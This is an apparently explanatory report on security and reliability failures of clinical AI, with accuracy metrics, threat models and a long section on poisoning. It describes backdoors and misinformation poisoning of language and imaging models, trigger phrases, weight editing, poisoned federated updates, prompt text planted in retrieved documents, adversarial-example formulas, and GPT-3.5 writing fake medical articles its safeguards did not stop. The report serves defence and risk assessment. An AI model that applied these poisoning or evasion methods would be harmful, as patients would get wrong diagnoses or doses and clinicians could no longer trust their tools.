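# Security and reliability failures of AI in healthcare, and what regulation requires

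## Clinical AI systems and where they can fail

A clinical AI system is software with a learned model that informs diagnosis, treatment, triage or clinical documentation. A training program adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched a large set of past examples. Because no programmer wrote the rule that turns a patient's data into an output, a wrong answer usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The software is already common. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, with more in radiology than in any other field.

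An image classifier takes a scan and returns a finding. For example, the chest-imaging tools that the National Health Service (NHS) in England began to fund in 2023 move urgent X-rays and CT scans up the reading list and mark areas that may be abnormal. A risk score takes numbers and codes from the health record and returns a probability. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US record-software company Epic, estimates the probability that an inpatient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it. A language model takes text and produces new text, such as a draft note from a consultation transcript or an answer to a clinician's question about a drug. Regulation of language models is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

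Three legal terms recur in this report. A medical device is a product, including software on its own, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer is the company that makes the device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country designates to check products before sale. The FDA regulates only a subset of health-care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

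Any of these systems can have security failures, which someone causes deliberately, or reliability failures, which no one intends. Either kind can originate at almost any stage of a system's life.

### The life of a sepsis score

The Epic model is a convenient one to follow, because outside researchers have tested both of its versions.

Developers train a sepsis prediction model on old hospital records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 2 of Epic's model uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. Each past patient must also be labelled as having sepsis or not, and no single blood test settles that. Epic used an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows a different sepsis system, in a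 large health-care organisation, that used the clinicians' diagnosis as the label. The two can disagree about the same patient, so a model trained on one can look worse when a hospital scores it against the other. Labelling mistakes and unrepresentative records enter the training data by accident. Someone able to add or alter records can also plant errors on purpose, which is called data poisoning.

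Failures can also arise in training. Version 1 was a regression with fixed weights. Version 2, released in November 2022, trains a set of decision trees on each hospital's data. This should suit local patients better, but bad data can enter at hundreds of hospitals, and hundreds of slightly different models need checking. If a developer starts from a ready-made model, the supplier may have hidden a backdoor in it, a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model can also retain traces of individual patients in its parameters, which someone may later extract.

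Then the developer validates the model by testing it on patients who played no part in training. The easier way is to hold back some patients from the same data set. External validation is a much harder test because it uses patients from a place or period that the developer did not use to build the model. External validations of version 1 produced AUROCs (a ranking measure explained below, on which guessing scores 0.5) from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Results also depend on how the evaluator counts predictions. The software recalculates the score throughout a stay, and an evaluator can judge either each patient's highest score or every prediction. A patient with one high score among fifty low ones counts as flagged under the first method and as almost entirely unflagged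 under the second.

A hospital could refuse a weak product at the point of purchase. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the NHS chest-imaging programme through 51 interviews and 57 observed meetings and other activities. Groups of hospitals received an average of 6.6 bids each. Some members of the selection panels doubted their own ability to tell the bids apart, and several said there was too much technical documentation to make an informed choice. In the ten networks studied, two of the sixteen suppliers won all the contracts. This concentration matters for security because, as Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022) point out in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, an attacker who damages a shared model does harm at many sites rather than one.

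Local integration connects the product to the hospital's record system or, for scans, its image archive, and each new connection gives attackers another route in. Ramsay and colleagues found that hospital trusts often had to do this work one by one because their archives and radiology systems differed. Project teams tested the tools on old images, then ran them in "shadow mode", where the software processes current patients' data before it is used in their care. By June 2025, about a year and a half after the planned start, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools in clinical services. For a sepsis score, integration determines which laboratory field feeds which input, and a wrong mapping can produce plausible but incorrect scores.

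In daily use, a model's inputs keep changing. Test results arrive late, wards change how they record observations, and the patient population ages. These are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Attackers can also manipulate inputs at this stage, for example by altering a scan or by adding a sentence to a referral letter so that a language model treats it as an instruction. They may also try to extract patient data by querying the model.

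Updating an AI system brings back the risks of every earlier stage, because a new version brings new training data and makes the hospital's old test results out of date. Changes around the model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. For tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends an impact assessment whenever the scanner, staining or software changes, new validation where the change warrants it, and a plan for returning to the previous version. It treats retraining as an option after someone has found the cause of a problem. This is sensible because retraining on data spoiled by an attacker or a broken interface would build the fault into the model.

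### What the accuracy figures measure

Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 inpatients, of whom 70 have sepsis. These figures are invented, but the 7% rate is realistic because 6.4% to 7.0% of cases had sepsis in the system that Kopanitsa followed.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score raises an alert | 56 | 93 | 149 |
| No alert | 14 | 837 | 851 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

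Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition (here, sepsis) that the test flags: 56 of 70, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it leaves unflagged: 837 of 930, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 56 of 149, or about 38%.

Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 89.3% here. Software that never raised an alert would reach 93%, so accuracy is a poor guide for uncommon conditions.

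PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If the same score, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on wards where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 16 of them along with 98 patients without it. PPV falls to 14%, and staff will trust the model much less even though it hasn't changed.

All of these numbers change with the alert threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on it. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the sick patient has the higher score in about 52,080 of them, counting each tie as half a pair.

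A model can have a high AUROC but a low PPV. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of the Epic model on 227,091 inpatient stays in four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but PPV was low and the model produced many alerts. *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and PPV at the threshold clinicians will use.

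AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between predicted risk and how often the condition occurs. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but many more patients would cross the alert threshold. In the first six months of use of the sepsis system in Kopanitsa's study, AUROC barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, but the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low ones too low.

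### Accidents, attacks and what a good average is worth

The distinction between attacks and accidents is standard. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, separated intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security in the same way. Its example of an accident is a user relying on wrong medical advice that a language model gave because of gaps in its training data.

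The output alone often won't show whether a failure was accidental or deliberate. A mislabelled record looks the same whether a clerk made a mistake or a saboteur entered it. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different tests.

If the next 1,000 patients resemble the 1,000 test patients, which is a large assumption, the hospital can expect about 107 errors, as in the table, spread over patients in roughly the same way. The table therefore helps the hospital estimate reliability. But an attacker who wants a wrong result for one particular patient can try changes to that patient's data until the output flips, and the 837 correct "no alert" results are little evidence of how hard that would be. The table may not reveal a backdoor at all, because a model with one can produce exactly the same table as a clean model if none of the test patients carries the trigger.

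*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's average-case performance from its worst-case performance. It also reports that systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to hold up worse under attack, and that hardening a system can reduce its accuracy. So a high score on the usual tests is no reassurance that a system is secure, and a manufacturer that competes on accuracy has some reason to neglect security.

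A defender can learn a little from the average. If a classifier already misclassifies tilted or noisy images, which Siva Kumar and colleagues list among the unintentional failures, an attacker has an easy way in. But this only suggests where to look, and a hospital that wants to know about attacks has to test for them.

### Threat models

Testers cannot determine whether a system is secure without a threat model, which is a description of who might attack it, with what access and for what purpose.

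*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on health-care AI, describes the potential attackers. Patients might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list, or a false negative to avoid a stigmatising diagnosis, but they can usually influence only the data they supply themselves. Clinicians can query the system and alter its inputs, and a dishonest one could use it to justify unnecessary treatment. A company that hosts the model may control the training data and the model itself; researchers mostly assume that such a company follows the rules but may pry. Insurers may have the most money at stake, but they have little direct access, so they would need a partner. Outside criminals tend to get in through old operating systems and badly protected image archives.

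Vassilev and colleagues distinguish what attackers can access (the training data, the model, the inputs, or only the query interface) from what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. White-box experiments help find the worst case, while black-box experiments are closer to what an outsider could do. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information.

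*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) considers an insulin-dosing app that receives glucose readings from a connected meter. An outsider tampers with the readings on their way to the app, and the patient gets a wrong and possibly fatal dose even though the app's model works as its developers intended. Passwords on the app would not help much, because the attacker never touches it. More generally, of the eleven kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, seven involve no breach of access in the traditional sense, because the attacker uses the system the way any user would.

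### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes in four grades, and a reader should know which one stands behind a claim.

The most common evidence for attacks is an experiment on a research model. In one experiment cited by Siva Kumar and colleagues, researchers made 8% of the training data for a warfarin-dosing model malicious, which changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half the patients. Such experiments show that an attack can work under their threat model, but not whether anyone could get malicious records into a real manufacturer's data.

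Tests of products in use, like the one on version 2 of the Epic model, give the best evidence of reliability because they measure the performance hospitals actually get, but there are too few of them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices authorised in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

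In an analytical scenario, experts trace a path to harm without carrying it out. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices this way and judged 11 vulnerable to false data from connected equipment. Their reasoning may be sound, but nobody attacked the 11 devices, and the count doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

Incident reports document failures in real systems, which experiments cannot do, but they don't show how often those systems fail relative to their use, and they often don't identify the cause. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of adverse-event reports to the FDA in which more than 80% of events involved missing or wrong data at the point of capture. The attacker in their paper would also interfere at that point, and a report of a wrong reading does not by itself show whether someone tampered with the data.

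The grades are spread unevenly across the three kinds of system. Of the security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 41.1% concerned diagnosis from images and 2% concerned predicting disease risk. Large studies have measured how often sepsis scores err without being attacked, but most arguments about attacking them rely on experiments on other kinds of model.

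## Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data without access to the hospital, possibly years before the hospital installs the software. Attackers can also plant text in the documents that a language model looks up while it answers, without changing the model. For retrieval tools already in use, hidden instructions in such documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

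### How false examples change a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The training program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's outputs with the labels, and calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. It moves every weight a small step in that direction and takes the next batch. The program doesn't check whether the labels are true, so it also adjusts the weights to fit mislabeled examples.

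Take a very simple classifier that adds up weighted features of a chest X-ray and converts the total into p, the probability that the image is normal. For one image with label y (1 for normal, 0 for abnormal), the training step changes the weight on feature x by

Δw = η(y − p)x

where η is a small constant. Now suppose an attacker adds a small mark to some X-rays of sick patients and labels them normal. Let x be 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise. On a clean image x is 0, so the step is 0 too, and a million clean images would leave this weight exactly where it was. On a marked image y is 1 and p is below 1, so the weight goes up a little each time. After enough marked images, the mark outweighs any sign of disease. The model now has a backdoor with the mark as its trigger, and it still classifies unmarked images correctly.

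In a real network, many features share the same weights, so clean examples partly weaken a backdoor. But the calculation shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

Broad misinformation has no trigger. The attacker writes false articles about vaccines, for example, and hopes that the model will repeat their claims to anyone who asks. True articles use the same words and push the weights the other way. If a fraction q of the relevant sentences make the false claim, and the model gives that claim probability p, the usual training loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. Diluting the false articles with true text therefore helps here, but only if the true text is about the same topic. If vaccines made up 0.1% of the training text (an invented figure), false articles amounting to 0.001% of all the training text would be 1% of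 the text about vaccines.

In the crudest attacks, which are untargeted, the attacker only wants the model to perform badly and may, for instance, scramble labels. This usually requires poisoning a much larger share of the data than a targeted attack does, because the false examples have to outweigh the true ones across the whole task, and the drop in accuracy reveals the attack. The warfarin experiment described above, with 8% malicious data, is closest to this type.

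### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In the best-known experiment on medical text, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They judged seven of its 22 parts, including the web archive Common Crawl and the code-sharing site GitHub, vulnerable because outsiders could get unvetted text into them. Most of the medical content came from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, which they counted as stable, but a significant part came from Common Crawl.

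The team picked 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents, according to TechSpot. The team generated the fake articles with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose safeguards did not stop it from writing them. A batch of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, cost less than $100.

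In the first round, Alber and colleagues trained one clean model and six poisoned ones. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens. Fake articles on one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of each poisoned model's training text. The poisoned models produced more harmful text than the clean one about the attacked topics and, as TechSpot reports, about medical topics the team had not targeted.

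The team then lowered the share of poisoned training tokens, using misinformation about vaccines, and also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest share that significantly affected a 4-billion-parameter model was 0.001%. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 fake articles, which cost $5 to generate.

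To judge harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a passage and let it continue. They read hundreds of the resulting passages, from both clean and poisoned models, and recorded which could harm a patient. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of answers contained wrong information at the lowest level of poisoning. Clean models also write some harmful medical text, so the increase over their rate is a better measure of the poisoning's effect.

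Standard tests did not detect this harm, as the poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks of exam questions and questions about research abstracts. The questions cover a wide range of medicine, so probably few of them concern the poisoned topics, and one benchmark has only 272 questions. The benchmarks also measure only which of the given answers the model ranks highest, whereas the harm appeared in free text. Models this small probably score not far above chance on licensing questions even without poisoning, which leaves little room for a decline.

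Alber and colleagues tried three common fixes on their larger poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant abstracts from a library of 23 million, and trained a model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. I would not conclude much about commercial chatbots from this.

 

The models had no training in following instructions, as the researchers themselves point out, and the retrieval test drew on only nine different abstracts.

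The paper's proposed remedy checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the relations between them. GPT-4 breaks each passage into simple statements, such as "this drug may treat this disease." Software then looks for each statement's closest match among 416,302 relations extracted from PubMed and flags the statement if the graph does not support it. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

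Those figures make the check look better than it is. Its accuracy was 78.1%, and the three numbers are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's passages were harmful, then out of 1,000 passages the check would flag 64 of the 70 harmful ones and about 525 of the 930 harmless ones. Its PPV would be about 11%, and clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings.

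Harmful text also does not always lead to a harmful decision. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight language models on false statements about capital cities, then fed each model's answers into a fixed decision rule in a guessing game. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. In the game, choices of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true statements. For some facts that a model still got right on direct questions, its choices in the game shifted towards the false answer. The study did not test medical decisions, but its results suggest that a count of harmful passages could overstate or understate the effect on patients.

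### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studies backdoors in 72 language models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

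The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

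The same pattern appeared when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

Alber and colleagues give their dose as a percentage and Souly and colleagues give theirs as a number of documents, but both can be converted to tokens. Alber's 2,000 articles contained one million tokens, an average of 500 per article. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

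| | Alber and colleagues, lowest dose | Souly and colleagues, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | about 100 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned documents | about 2,000 | 250 |
| Poisoned tokens | about 1,000,000 | 420,000 |
| Share of training tokens | 0.001% | 0.00016% |
| Effect | more harmful text about medicine | gibberish after a trigger |

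Alber's attack used about 2.4 times as many poisoned tokens as Souly's, in eight times as many documents. At Alber's poisoning percentage, the training data for Souly's largest model would have contained 2.6 million poisoned tokens. That is roughly 1,550 documents of Souly's length, about six times as many as the attack needed.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Clean text practically never contains the trigger phrase, so it doesn't teach the model a competing response, and adding more of it makes little difference. But a larger collection of web text also contains more true text about vaccines, which competes with the false claims. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, Alber and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100. This assumes that the number of poisoned articles has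 to grow in proportion to the data. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation, but Souly's experiments did not test it because all of them used triggers.

Both teams put the poisoned text directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish it, wait for a developer to collect it, and get it past any filters the developer uses. Generating the text is easy, so these steps probably determine whether an attack is practical. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

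### Poisoned fine-tuning

Makers of clinical software usually fine-tune an existing language model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. This smaller set is a more convenient target for poisoning than the original training data, because a few hundred poisoned examples make up a larger share of it and the model is trained on them last.

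Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They note that researchers know less about how an attacker would get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data, although outside contractors often supply that data.

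The usual tests also fail to detect medical versions of the attack. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored about as well as clean versions on three medical benchmarks. A developer who reran the benchmarks after fine-tuning would therefore see no sign of the poisoning in the scores.

Some triggers are ordinary medical words. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) presents one attack in which the word "fever" pushes a classifier towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure, and another in which questions about eyesight make a chatbot recommend a particular clinic. The second could be used for commercial fraud, and a filter that looks for dangerous advice would miss it. Common words have a drawback for the attacker, because clean records also mention fever and so counteract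 the poisoned ones, whereas a nonsense word would not appear in clean records.

An attacker who controls the model file can tamper with the model without poisoning its training data, so checking that data would not reveal the attack. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT, whose makers edited an open model and put it on a public model-sharing site.

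### Backdoors in imaging models

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted a backdoor in a small pneumonia classifier trained on 4,708 chest X-rays. Tamang added a small bright square to 1% of the X-rays, about 47 images, and labelled them all as the same class. When the square appeared on new images from the other class, the model gave the attacker's label 98.9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data.

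These X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a nine-pixel square covered more than 1% of the picture. A clinical X-ray has millions of pixels, so a mark of that size would be much harder for a model to learn from. The experiment shows how little poison can be enough in a small data set, but not how much it would take to compromise a commercial product.

This kind of attack also requires access first to the training data and later to the patient's image, because the trigger has to be in the scan when the model reads it. An attacker could avoid needing access to the image by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a feature shared by one group of patients. The resulting errors would look like ordinary bias.

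### Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital the current model, each hospital trains it on its own patient records, and the server averages the changes they send back. If 50 hospitals are weighted equally, each contributes 2% of the average.

A malicious hospital can train on poisoned records or tamper directly with the changes it submits. If those changes are large enough, its 2% share can dominate the average. The standard countermeasure is robust aggregation, in which the server limits the influence of extreme submissions, for example by using a median. But an attacker can keep the poisoned changes within the range that honest hospitals produce. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review, Abtahi,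 Seoane and colleagues consider existing robust methods inadequate against such attackers. Honest contributions also vary widely because hospitals treat different patients, so a strict filter might throw out those of a specialist cancer centre.

Federated learning protects privacy, but it also weakens security somewhat. Nobody can inspect the records behind a suspicious change, so it is harder to find out who is responsible.

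### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system, typically with attack success rates of at least 60%. They estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months and sometimes years. They also constructed eight attack scenarios:

| Target | Route | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
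|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Images planted in a hospital archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Biased feedback during fine-tuning | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Federated pathology classifier | One compromised hospital | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Models trained on AI-written notes | Visits by 200–500 fake patients | Over 1 year or never | Low |
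| Organ allocation | Altered records of past allocations | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Altered records of past crises | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial medical model | Poisoning at the supplier | Over 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues describe these scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents. The detection times come from expert judgment, and only two of the eight scenarios have the 6 to 12 months that the summary presents as common. They reserve "high" confidence for scenarios that health-care experiments directly support, and they give it to none of the eight. They attribute part of the delay in detection to privacy law.

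The list is still useful for finding weak points. For example, a hospital that retrains a model on its own image archive might not have thought about who can add images to the archive. But risk calculations should not treat the times to detection as measured values.

The sample count has better support, although not for every kind of model. Souly's experiments support it well for language models. For imaging, Abtahi and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 and 2019 and describe the tests as mostly on everyday photographs, with some medical images. They credit the 2018 paper with results on vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, so at least that citation must be wrong. For federated language models, they cite an instruction-tuning paper that, according to Souly and colleagues, describes an attack on a single language model. An appendix lists further references, but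 the main table is a weak basis for precise ranges.

The count may carry over from text to images, because the calculation with the marked X-rays applies to any model trained in small steps on a feature that clean data lacks. Developers also usually train imaging models on each image several times, which gives the poison more chances to work. However, a faint mark in a large image is harder to learn than a distinctive phrase, and developers often crop, rotate or rescale images during training, which may damage the trigger.

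Tamang's results don't show whether the number of poisoned images needed stays the same as a data set grows. About 47 poisoned X-rays were enough, fewer than the review's range of 100 to 500. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the set. But the two data sets differ in many ways besides size. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned scans at, say, 250 and increase the clean ones from 10,000 to a million. Until someone does that with realistic medical images, the review's range is a plausible guess for radiology.

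### Finding the poison

Two established methods look for poisoned images by examining a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Poisoned images often produce unusual activations even when the final output looks normal.

Spectral signatures works on one class at a time. It finds the direction in which the activations of the class's images vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. Poisoned images should get the highest scores. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. In Tamang's version, the limit is 35% of the class.

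| Data set | Images poisoned | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Activation clustering, share of poisoned images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods did well on the X-rays but failed on the most heavily poisoned photographs, where the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang combined the two scores, but that could not help where both methods had failed.

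Clustering probably failed because of the 35% limit. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if 10% of all images are poisoned and given the same label, they make up half of that class. Neither group is then small enough to flag. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but simple geometry may account for it. If a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, the class average lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean images to the poisoned ones. The squared distances of poisoned and clean images from that average are then in the ratio (1 − ε)² to ε². At 9% contamination, which is what 1% poisoning produces in CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 100 to 1. At 50% it is 1 to 1, so the score cannot separate them.

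This is less alarming than it looks, because few attackers could corrupt a tenth of a data set. Tamang did not test the more realistic case of 250 poisoned images among a million. False alarms would matter a great deal in a set that size. On entirely clean photographs, clustering flagged about 3% of images in two of five runs and none in the others, and 3% of a million is 30,000 images for someone to inspect. Tamang also notes that other researchers have designed triggers for medical images specifically to evade existing defences.

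For text classifiers, Afane and colleagues propose SCOUT, which looks for words with too much influence. It trains a temporary model, removes each word from each example, and measures how much the score for the suspected target label falls. It then averages the changes for each word, treats words above a chosen percentile as possible triggers, and deletes the examples with that label that contain them. The developer trains the final model on the remaining data. Afane and colleagues report that SCOUT detects their medical triggers as well as older ones and preserves accuracy on clean inputs. It adds about 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

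SCOUT has a weakness in medicine, where some words ought to be influential. For example, "consolidation" in a radiology report is good evidence of pneumonia. Because the method sets its threshold at a percentile, some words will always exceed it, even in clean data. Deleting every example that contains those words could remove the most informative cases, so someone with clinical knowledge should probably review the flagged words first.

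Abtahi and colleagues recommend running several different models side by side and investigating when they disagree in a suspicious pattern, such as only for one group of patients. This is sensible because an attacker is unlikely to have poisoned every supplier's model in the same way. However, Abtahi and colleagues list the method as "unvalidated" and have not estimated how many alerts it would produce. Its practical advantage is that a hospital can use it on finished products by comparing their outputs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the training data and the model's internal activations, and SCOUT requires the training data, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually has neither.

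## Inputs manipulated at the time of use

An attacker who controls the inputs to a trained model can often manipulate its output. With a scan classifier, the attacker alters the image. With a language model, the attacker adds text to a referral letter, a patient record or an image, or plants a document in the collection from which the model retrieves information. These attacks change neither the training data nor the model's weights, so a search for poisoned training data would not detect them.

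### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model misreads it. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows with the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any one pixel. In training, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker uses the same calculus on the image to raise it.

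The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It works out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε.

An invented example shows why such small changes can matter. A simple model reads an image of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, adds up the weighted pixels, and converts the total into a probability of disease. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker shifts each pixel by 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital picture, in whichever direction raises the total. Together, the 50,176 shifts raise the total by about 1.97, enough to raise the probability from 27% to 73%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels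 out, and its typical effect on the total is 224 times smaller, so a model that passes a test on noisy images can still fail against an attacker.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought the problem to medicine in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), and much of their argument was about financial incentives. US doctors and hospitals bill insurers for what they do, and some already pick billing codes that overstate it. If an insurer lets a model approve claims, the provider that profits from an approval also supplies the image the model evaluates. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) cites their example of a fraudulent claim that is approved because a model misjudges the risk. A dishonest provider could more simply submit another patient's scan. An adversarial change is worth the trouble mainly when the insurer checks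 that the image belongs to the patient, or when a person will also look at it.

### When the attacker cannot see the model

The formula uses the gradient, which an attacker can calculate directly only with access to the weights. An attacker without that access can train a similar model, attack that one, and hope the altered image also fools the target. Alternatively, the attacker can query the target with the image nudged in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and estimate the slope from the difference between the outputs. If the product returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class and move it step by step towards the patient's image, keeping the label wrong.

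With 500 steps and an assumed 20 random directions per step, the slope method needs 20,000 queries for one image, which takes time. A hospital that logs its queries could notice them, unless the attacker has a private copy of the software to practise on.

An attacker who cannot see inside a model is less hindered when the model returns more detailed output. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that alters medical images so that a search component would rank them highly. The attack was nearly as successful without access to gradients as with it, and each image took about 4.4 minutes to make. But the attacker could still get numerical similarity scores for every trial image. A product that shows only "normal" or "abnormal" reveals much less per query.

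The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. According to the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, this can make the model less accurate on patients' unaltered images.

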